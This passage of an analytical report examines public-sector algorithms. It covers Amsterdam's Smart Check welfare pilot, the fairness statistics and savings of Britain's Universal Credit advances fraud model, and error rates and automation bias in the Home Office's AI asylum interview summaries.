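Some critics thought that no version of Smart Check would have been acceptable. From the autumn of 2021, the city consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. In response to its comments, the developers used fewer variables and dropped age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city also wanted to catch honest mistakes that lead to debt, but the council's point about proportion still applies. When few applications contain errors, even a fairly good model puts many people under suspicion for each error it finds.

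Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote that reweighting by migration background might reduce the overall disparity while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes, and that nobody would easily notice. The larger disparity for parents after reweighting is evidence that correcting for one group can harm another. De Zwart also doubted that a city may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do, and asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

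Better safeguards may not persuade benefit recipients to trust AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which summarises research on recipients' attitudes and uses Smart Check as an example, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. Amsterdam's elected city council also had little say in the pilot. Its members learned of it only in March 2023, the month in which officials had planned to start it.

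Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, complains that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. De Zwart's argument about hidden combinations of characteristics also applies to caseworkers, and their judgments can't be inspected the way the model's curves can. This is a good reason to examine the caseworkers' decisions, but not to deploy a model that had failed to outperform them. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

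## Britain's Universal Credit advances model: monitoring a system in daily use

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment, which is hard for people without savings, so the department offers advances. *Universal credit review*, from the British research institute IFS, describes these as interest-free loans. A predictive model scores requests for advances and flags some for an official to check. Amsterdam stopped its model after a pilot of a few months, but DWP has used this one for years and has had to monitor it while it affects real claimants.

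Fraud in Universal Credit advances led DWP to adopt the model. The department had begun to take applications online, and in 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending watchdog, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts this history and dates the model to 2021, while Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* says DWP deployed it in May 2022. Before it had the model, DWP paid advances only to claimants who had attended an appointment in person.

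DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion in total, or about £570 each.

### What happens to a flagged request

DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a supervised classifier trained on past requests whose outcomes officials had recorded. When a request arrives, the model uses the details of the claim to calculate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance before any money is paid. The model cannot decline a request itself.

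DWP relies heavily on withholding information from this employee, who sees no risk rating and is not told that the referral came from the model. The department also refers some requests that the model rated low-risk, as a control group. Both measures are meant to stop officials from simply agreeing with the model, which they might do if every file showed a high risk score.

How well this works depends on the proportion of referrals that are control cases, which DWP does not give. If only one in twenty were, an experienced official could safely assume that any given file had been flagged as suspicious. Hiding the score also means that the official gets no hint about which part of the claim looked odd and has to check everything.

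Someone whose advance is declined can ask again or appeal, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim. DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model flagged and an official then approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control picked out. This median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out honest people who gave up when asked for more documents. Even a short delay may matter to someone who is borrowing because they have no money.

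### The July 2025 fairness assessment

The assessment compares groups using relative likelihood, which is one percentage divided by another:

relative likelihood = share of a group with some outcome / share of the comparison group with that outcome.

A value of 2 means that the outcome is twice as common in the group as in the comparison group. DWP always used the largest group as the comparison, so it compared other age groups with people aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals. It looked at two outcomes, referral (the share of scored requests that the model rated high-risk) and correct referral (the share of those requests that an official then refused). Correct referral is one minus the false discovery rate if every refusal is right.

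The department then used 95% confidence intervals to check whether chance could explain each ratio. To judge whether the difference was large enough to matter, it used the four-fifths rule, which comes from American guidelines on hiring tests. A ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 counts as a small difference, and any other ratio is "notable". Amsterdam's data scientists used the same range for their holiday rental model.

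| Group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood of correct referral | Both together (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Claimants reporting an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

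The last column multiplies the two ratios to give the relative likelihood that the model flags a request and an official refuses it. All the published differences were statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag someone aged 55 to 65 as someone aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's flagged requests only 58% as often. The figure for people aged 66 and over is far more extreme, but DWP warns against reading much into it because this group makes up only 0.1% of the data. People over 65 can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or when moving from the older tax credits. If the data cover roughly as many requests as the department paid, the group would number about a thousand people, which is enough to rule out chance but leaves the exact ratio uncertain. One possible explanation is that the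 model was trained on few genuine requests from people this age and treated unusual claims as suspicious.

When an outcome is rare, the four-fifths band can miss a gap between groups if the more common outcome is counted instead. If the model flags 1% of one group and 2% of another, the relative likelihood of being flagged is 2, far outside the band, but the relative likelihood of *not* being flagged is 98/99, or 0.99, well inside it. The same thing happens with correct referrals. If officials refused 10% of flagged requests from people aged 35 to 44, they would have refused 5.8% of those from people aged 55 to 65. That is a notable gap, but the false discovery rates would be 90% and 94.2%, a ratio of 1.05. DWP counted the rarer outcome in each case, which was the more demanding choice because it makes gaps easier to see.

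### Whether consistent disparities are a good outcome

DWP expects the two ratios to move in the same direction, but does not expect them to be equal across groups. If the model flags a group more often and officials also refuse a larger share of that group's flagged requests, the department takes this as a sign that the model's flags reflect actual fraud, and calls it a "good" outcome. Couples and people reporting an illness passed because both of their ratios were below 1. The two youngest age groups also passed, but the groups aged 45 and over failed.

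The rule treats the share of flags that are correct as a measure of how common fraud is in a group, which it is not. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, and 200 in each group are fraudulent. In the first group the model flags 100 requests and is right about 50 of them. In the second it flags 50 and is right about 15. The second group's relative likelihoods are 0.5 for referral and 0.6 for correct referral, so it passes. Fraud is equally common in both groups, but the model catches only 7.5% of it in the second, compared with 25% in the first. The low figures for couples and for people reporting an illness could mean that these groups commit less fraud, or that the model misses more of theirs.

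The rule can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the model flags any request with at least a 30% chance of being fraudulent and estimates those chances perfectly. Two groups make the same number of requests. In the first, 100 requests have an 80% chance of fraud, 100 have a 40% chance, and the rest are below 30%, so officials find fraud in 60% of the flagged requests. In the second, 300 have a 40% chance and the rest are below 30%, so officials find fraud in only 40% of those flagged. The model fails the rule because it flags the second group more often and is right less often, even though the same threshold applies to everyone. DWP treats inconsistent ratios only as a reason to look further, and they justify little more than that.

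Whether couples were more likely than single claimants to be flagged and then cleared depends on figures the department did not publish. Couples were slightly less likely to be flagged, but officials refused a much smaller share of their flagged requests. If officials refused 10% of single claimants' flagged requests, couples were about 0.9 times as likely as single claimants to be flagged and then cleared. If officials refused 50%, couples were about 1.5 times as likely. The two ratios and the "good" outcome would be the same in either case.

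### Equal hit rates and unequal treatment

The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals, though officials refused flagged requests from both groups about equally often. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, and officials refuse 10 of those. It would then flag 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and officials would refuse 22. Officials would have checked the other 90 requests from UK nationals and 205 from non-UK nationals and found nothing wrong. As in Amsterdam, the results were similar on one measure and very unequal on another, so the similar refusal rates do not prove even treatment.

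Whether the extra checks are justified depends on how common fraud is among the requests the model did not flag. If fraud is 2.2 times as common in requests from non-UK nationals, the model catches the same share of it in both groups. If it is equally common in both, the model subjects non-UK nationals to much more scrutiny and misses more fraud among UK nationals.

DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a cluster of fraudulent requests from apparent non-UK nationals need not mean that non-UK nationals commit more fraud. But genuine claimants can still have to find documents because their details resemble those a fraud gang has invented. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred and more likely to have to provide additional evidence.

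The department is slightly inconsistent about nationality. It calls the correct-referral rates "equivalent" in one paragraph but lists non-UK nationals among the groups whose flags were less likely to be correct in another. It promised to retrain the model to reduce both the age and nationality disparities. It also concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep the model running, mainly because a human makes every decision.

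### A refusal is not a finding of fraud

All of these correct-referral figures are based on officials' refusals to pay advances. A refusal does not prove fraud, and no court or investigator has to agree with it. Some honest people will fail the check because they can't find a tenancy agreement in time, and some fraudsters will pass because their forged papers are good.

Such mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups than others, which would bias the comparison rather than just make it less precise. Suppose 100 requests from UK nationals are flagged, 50 are fraudulent, and officials refuse exactly those 50. Of 100 flagged requests from non-UK nationals, only 37 are fraudulent, but officials also refuse 12 honest people whose documents are abroad or in another language. The refusals are then 50 and 49, a relative likelihood of 0.98. Based on actual fraud, the figure would be 0.74, which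 falls in the range DWP treats as notable.

The same decisions also feed back into the model, which, according to DWP, learns from the outcomes of past advance requests. If officials tend to refuse one kind of honest claimant, the model will learn to flag such people, officials will go on refusing them, and the department's statistics will count the flags as correct. Hiding the score from officials doesn't break this loop, because their habit doesn't depend on it.

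DWP could have a second team recheck a sample of refusals and approvals more thoroughly to estimate how often officials get these decisions wrong. Evidence on how well officials correct AI output comes from another British system, which summarises asylum interviews.

### What a random sample of low-risk requests adds

Without checks on unflagged cases, an agency can't calculate the base rate, the false positive rate or the share of fraud that the model catches. Retraining makes the problem worse. If the model never flags a certain kind of request, officials never refuse one, and the next version is trained on records that show no fraud of that kind.

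DWP's control group is a remedy for this, and a better one than many agencies have. Because the department picks low-risk requests at random, the share that officials refuse in the sample estimates the share they would refuse among all low-risk requests. If they refused 33 out of 1,000, the department would know that roughly 3.3% of unflagged requests had a problem that the model missed. A breakdown of the sample by nationality would also show whether the model flags one group's requests more readily than another's, but the July 2025 assessment does not include one.

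The department does have one comparison. Officials confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in a random sample, which the department usually rounds to "three times more effective". The sample is described as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant that half the sample came from each group, the ratio could never exceed 2, because the sample's rate would be (*h* + *l*)/2, which is at least *h*/2, where *h* is the refusal rate among high-risk requests and *l* is the rate among low-risk ones. The figure of 2.9 is possible only if the department weighted the results, or if "equal proportions" means that it took the same percentage of each group, say 1% of high-risk requests and 1% of low-risk ones. In the second case, the sample would have the same mix as all requests, and 2.9 would compare the model with picking requests at random.

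On that reading, the published figures put upper limits on numbers that the department keeps secret. The model can't have flagged more than 100% of people aged 66 and over. Since it flagged them 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, it flagged at most about 2% of the younger group. Applying the other ratios shows that it flagged fewer than 6% of requests overall. The share of fraud it catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags, so it catches at most about one fraudulent request in six.

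The hit rate also has an upper limit. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5% of their value. If the share of requests with something wrong is similar, officials refuse at most about 22% of flagged requests and approve the rest.

The following invented figures fit within these limits and match the number of refusals the department has disclosed, about 2,300 a year.

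| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,300 | 20,700 | 23,000 |
| Not flagged | 46,000 | 1,331,000 | 1,377,000 |
| Total | 48,300 | 1,351,700 | 1,400,000 |

Here one flagged request in ten is fraudulent, which is 2.9 times the base rate of 3.45%. The other nine are genuine, even though the model flags only 1.5% of all genuine requests (its false positive rate). The model catches about 5% of the fraud and misses about £26 million. Other figures would also fit, but a higher hit rate would mean that the model catches a smaller share of the fraud.

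### Three times better than random, and under £5 million

The estimate of 2,300 refusals a year comes from a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee by Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most £714 a request and about £1.7 million a year. DWP did not answer when PublicTechnology, a sister title of Trendall's publication, asked whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost.

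Even £5 million may overstate the savings, because it counts every refused request as a loss prevented. Advances are loans, so an honest person who was wrongly refused would have paid the money back. A refused fraudster can also apply again and succeed. But the model may deter some people from attempting fraud, and a count of refusals doesn't include them.

The savings and the figure of 2.9 are compatible, because the figure measures how accurate a flag is compared with chance, while the savings depend on how many flags there are and how much money each involves. A model that flagged only ten requests a year could still be 2.9 times better than random. The department has also written that the model "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of advances fraud. The NAO's 2020 figures work out at £65 million to £98 million a year. DWP's own estimates, which use a wider definition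 of fraud, were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. Fraud may well have halved since 2020. But if the model went into service in May 2022, any fall up to March of that year had other causes. The two later ranges also overlap too much to show how far fraud has fallen since. Schofield attributed most of the prevented fraud to the department's controls as a whole.

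The ranges are wide because the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, so it infers the level from its wider fraud statistics. This is surprising, because the control group's random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests should yield an estimate if properly weighted. The samples may be too small, or the checks too light, to support a published figure.

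Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, told PublicTechnology that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP had justified it partly by the amount of fraud and partly by the model's effectiveness. The department's best argument is that everyone previously had to attend an appointment, while the model sends fewer than 6% of people to a check, though other fraud controls also helped make this change possible. Theburden is now concentrated on certain groups, so it is important that DWP can tell which groups those are.

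### The characteristics that DWP could not test

British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and religion. The assessment covers only age, which DWP could calculate from dates of birth. Equality questions are optional for Universal Credit claimants, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Fewer than 70% of the claimants whom the model rated high-risk had done so.

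Nationality, couple status and reported illness are not protected characteristics. DWP included them to understand the model better, and warns that they cannot stand in for race, marriage or disability. Because DWP had data on only one protected characteristic, it also could not look at groups defined by a combination of them, such as older women.

The department rightly worries that people who answer may differ from those who don't. If 600 out of 1,000 flagged claimants state their sex and half of those are women, the share of women among all 1,000 could be anything from 30% to 70%. At a 70% response rate with the same split, the range is still 35% to 65%. The 70% threshold is a convention, and nothing important changes when the response rate crosses it.

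In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" while treating the missing data as an excuse. The department has responded to criticism of the model by saying that people make the final decision and that safeguards protect genuine claimants. Those safeguards act mostly after the referral, so they may stop a biased flag from leading to a wrongful refusal, but they can't prevent the extra check and the delay. Without the missing data, nobody can measure how unevenly these fall on claimants.

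DWP could probably still test the model for fairness despite the missing responses. It could publish the results with the range of uncertainty that non-response creates, and look separately at flagged requests that officials approved. Fraudsters have little reason to fill in an optional questionnaire, so the response rate may be higher among genuine claimants, whom a fairness test is meant to protect. DWP could also collect some of the missing data through a short survey of a random few hundred of these claimants.

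### What the public can see

For a long time DWP published very little. In early 2024 it told Parliament that screening its fraud models for bias had "not identified any areas of concern", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In December 2024 a minister refused to release the equality assessment done before the model was introduced, saying publication would make the model less effective against fraud, as Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) records. The statistics the department published seven months later showed notable disparities by age and nationality. The earlier screening may have used different data or a different test, but outsiders could not check the assurance at the time.

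Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is meant to prevent this. Public bodies fill in a standard form for each algorithmic tool and post it online. Ministers introduced the standard in 2021, and the government made it mandatory for its departments in 2024, though this requirement comes from guidance and is not yet law. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) counted 125 records, of which 11 mention fraud.

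DWP posted the record for the advances model on 16 December 2025 but withheld 17 fields. It cited section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld fields include the type of model, the size and source of the training data, how the department cleaned those data, and how often it uses the model.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a fraudster who knew which details raise the score could change them. Amsterdam accepted that risk when it let journalists examine its model. But publishing the total number of flagged requests would barely help a fraudster avoid the model, and it would let outsiders replace the invented table above with a real one. Selman points out that a person who is refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain and have the refusal reviewed,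 but that the transparency standard has no such route. Departments therefore judge for themselves whether they have used the exemption properly.

### From the promised retraining to December 2026

DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and then repeat the fairness analysis. Trendall reported that the technology was still in use in April 2026, and PublicTechnology understood that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns that assessment. The Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September.

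The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of European citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements. In August it closed its own inquiry into reports that the model discriminated by nationality, without further action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says it visited the department and saw classified information, which assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage.

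That assurance is compatible with the ratio of 2.27 in the 2025 figures, because a model that ignores nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often, as Amsterdam found. The IMA may have seen evidence that addresses this disparity, or that separates European citizens from other non-UK nationals, but it cannot publish what it saw. Its decision does not mention retraining.

In October 2026 a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that no AI model at DWP refers claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This can be literally true while the advances model is running, because that model refers loan requests rather than benefit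 claims, and refers them to an official for review rather than to a fraud investigator. A reader who didn't know about the model would reasonably conclude from the answer that no such model existed.

The model is probably still in service. Trendall described it as in use in April, the IMA wrote about it in the present tense in August, and nothing in the October answer implies that the department has withdrawn it. A cyber-attack makes its most recent operation harder to establish. DWP took its online services down on 26 November, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported that the Universal Credit platform was back by 2 December, but that new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. If the model is scoring requests under these conditions, it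 faces a distribution shift, because claims now arrive by a different route from the one that produced most of its training data.

### A second model, for people already on the benefit

DWP is meanwhile testing another model on live claims. About 6,000 staff carry out Targeted Case Reviews, which are checks on existing Universal Credit claims, and the model helps choose which claims they review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of the selection criteria will stay confidential and that staff will make every decision. Dame Sarah Healey, who succeeded Schofield in August 2026, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

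The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told the same outlet that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants. For the advances model, the published figures show the same pattern for age and nationality but not for disability. Claimants who reported an illness were 0.37 times as likely as others to be flagged. However, reported illness isn't the same as disability in law, and the group may have been referring to other tools.

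According to the Lab, only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so about 79 in every 100 people reviewed go through the process needlessly. If the new model doubled the rate at which reviews find errors, that number would fall to 58. How far the total number of needless reviews fell would depend on how the department used the improvement. It could find the same number of errors with half the reviews, or carry out as many reviews as before and find twice as many errors.

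Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* recounts that in 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked why the department was paying for a targeted project when the reviews were finding errors in about 30% of claims, the same as random sampling. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. The live test can show whether he was right if the same staff also review a random selection of claims over the same months, without knowing which claims were chosen at random.

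## Asylum interview summaries in Britain: errors in a text that an official relies on

Asylum caseworkers in Britain read some text written by a language model, whereas the official who checks a flagged request for a Universal Credit advance reads the claim itself and never sees the model's score. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives them one tool that summarises the applicant's interview and another that answers questions about the applicant's country. A mistake in either tool's output could help send someone back to a place where they face torture.

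### The two tools and the decision they feed into

An asylum claim depends heavily on what the applicant says in a "substantive" interview, whose typed transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, considers the transcript alongside information about the applicant's country and writes a decision. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, sets out the test the caseworker applies. The caseworker first asks whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether they really fear persecution. If so, the caseworker asks whether persecution is reasonably likely if they return. If the claim is refused, the applicant can usually appeal to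 a tribunal.

Asylum Case Summarisation produces a short summary of the interview transcript for the caseworker. Summaries in the pilot version did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The designers had left out such references to keep the tool simple.

Caseworkers type questions into Asylum Policy Search, a chat tool that finds and summarises relevant passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to earlier requests for country information. The Home Office says caseworkers still need to open the full document.

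Both tools run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the government has not named the model in any published document. All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026, though ministerial answers to Parliament conflicted on the second date. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the summaries had become operational on 27 April. In another written answer, published the next day along with the first, Norris said they were not yet operational.

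### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with caseworkers who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
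| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes, or 32%, on reviewing transcripts, which implies that the task took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The policy search tool saved them about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged the information themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available, not because they were typical.

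Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them.

That 23% appears to be six people, because the only survey the Home Office analysed for this tool had 26 replies and the other percentages it reports also fit whole numbers out of 26. A sample this small is compatible with a true share of about 11% to 42% of users, and 34 of the 60 caseworkers did not reply. Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a caseworker who never compared a summary with the transcript could be fully confident in a bad one. There is no accuracy figure for the policy search, only the finding that 79% of survey respondents were confident in its answers and 5% were not.

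The Home Office also had reviewers check a sample of decisions. They upheld a similar proportion with and without each tool, and the Home Office concluded that the tools neither improved nor harmed decisions. The evaluation does not give the sample's size, but it could not have been large enough to support such a firm conclusion about the summaries. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and found fault with 10% of decisions both with and without the summaries, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points. The summary tool could therefore have raised the rate of faulty decisions from 10% to nearly 17% without the pilot detecting it.

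### What happened when the specialists' screening ended

The caseworkers in the pilot used only summaries that had passed a specialist's check, so nobody observed what officials did with a bad one. The 9% figure is the share of summaries that were bad before this check. Reviewers traced none of the faulty decisions to the tool, which is unsurprising because the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause them.

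In April 2026 an MP asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence, that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, and that it was setting up a way for staff to give feedback. He did not mention any screening of summaries before use. When asked that month for the tools' error rates, Norris repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%.

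The department checks a sample of the summaries afterwards. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the British immigration law information service EIN, reports that subject specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them. They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30.

The true failure rate is somewhat uncertain. The specialists passed 139 summaries and failed 45 (22%), so they presumably flagged the other 19 without failing them. All failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, and about eight were probably still waiting for one. The final number of failures would then be between 30 and 38 out of 203, or 15% to 19%. Open Rights Group calls both 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the pilot covered about as many summaries as the 334 cases logged with the tool, the difference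 between 9% and 15% is borderline statistically significant.

The two checks also used different standards. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the rules that Illingworth quotes from a Home Office reply, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for consistency with the transcript. Specialists also score "relevance", which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on a low relevance score alone. The failure rate therefore captures omissions only indirectly, for example if a specialist calls a summary with a glaring gap "not useful".

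Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found 30 summaries that failed both reviews in a sample of 203, so the inbox must miss most of them. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing the policy search tool. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that this testing had ended.

The time savings are also uncertain in live use. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing or in the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures do not show that the summaries slowed officials down. But they also do not support the assumption that the 23 minutes saved in a pilot lead to faster decisions.

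### Counting the errors in a summary

Checking a summary claim by claim is more informative than giving it a pass or fail mark, which does not show what is wrong. The checker splits the summary into separate claims, such as "police detained her in March" and "her brother is a party member", and compares each with the transcript, which may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it. The share of claims that the transcript supports measures how far a reader can trust what the summary states.

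Omissions have to be counted separately, starting from the transcript. Before seeing the summary, someone who knows asylum law lists the facts in the transcript that could affect the decision. A checker then counts how many of those facts the summary leaves out. The order matters because someone who reads the summary first may assume that the facts it includes are the important ones.

Suppose a summary makes 30 claims, 29 of them correct, and includes 17 of the 20 facts that an expert listed as important. Its claims are 97% accurate, but it covers only 85% of the important facts. A developer could raise the first number by making summaries shorter and vaguer, but that would probably lower the second. Neither number measures how serious an error is, since a wrong street name and a missing account of torture each count as one error. Checkers therefore also need to grade how much each error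 could change the decision.

A low error rate per claim can still produce many faulty summaries. If a summary contains 30 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. About one summary in four would contain at least one false claim.

The barristers' opinion lists several ways a language model may go wrong with a long personal account. It can invent facts, neglect the middle of a document, misjudge which facts are relevant, misread an ambiguous word or miss what a speaker only implies. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that many applicants' first language is not English, which increases the risk of misinterpretation. Checking the summary against the transcript will not reveal errors already in the transcript, such as an interpreter's mistake. The applicant could find such an error, but does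 not see the summary. Finding out whether a model describes some groups of people differently from others takes another kind of test, which researchers have tried on care records.

### How many clean cases are enough

Serious errors may be rare, and a sample can easily contain none even if the tool makes them. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

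(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Summaries checked, with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow per 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These limits apply separately to each group of applicants. To show a rate below 1% for each of ten nationalities, the Home Office would need 300 cases without a serious error from each, or 3,000 in all. The rule also assumes that checkers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 300 cases in which they found none support an upper bound of 2%.

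The Home Office's sample of 203 summaries contained 30 confirmed failures. If the department chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 11% and 20%, but it has not published how it chose them.

Open Rights Group emphasises that the 203 summaries were only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not its share of the total. A sample of 203 would be nearly as informative about 700,000 summaries as about 70,000. The actual number of summaries may also be much lower than 70,000. That estimate comes from multiplying an average monthly caseload by four, and it exceeds the 62,171 cases awaiting an initial decision at the end of September 2025. The low share does matter to individual applicants, because the check does not protect anyone whose summary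 was not in the sample.

### Whether the official catches the error

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained person makes every decision. In October 2026 a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully, a bad summary should do little damage.

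The barristers see a tension between this defence and the time savings. They suspect that caseworkers rely materially on the summaries, since checking everything against the transcript would leave hardly any time saved. Illingworth makes a similar point about the 23 minutes, which the pilot measured for reviewing transcripts. However, caseworkers may have saved time without skipping pages. They said the summary refreshed their memory and helped them see what the claim was about, and a long transcript is quicker to read for someone who already knows the story. Records of which pages caseworkers opened, and for how long, would help settle this, and the barristers recommend an audit trail of this kind.

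The pilot's evidence on over-reliance comes from interviews with 11 users of the summaries. None of them thought the summary had influenced their decision, but people can't judge this well because they don't know what they would have noticed without the summary.

Controlled experiments in medicine suggest that trained people often fail to correct wrong AI output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

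Experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, but they can still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. These percentages do not carry over to asylum caseworkers, who do a different job and have a transcript to consult, but they make it unsafe to assume that a trained reader will catch most errors.

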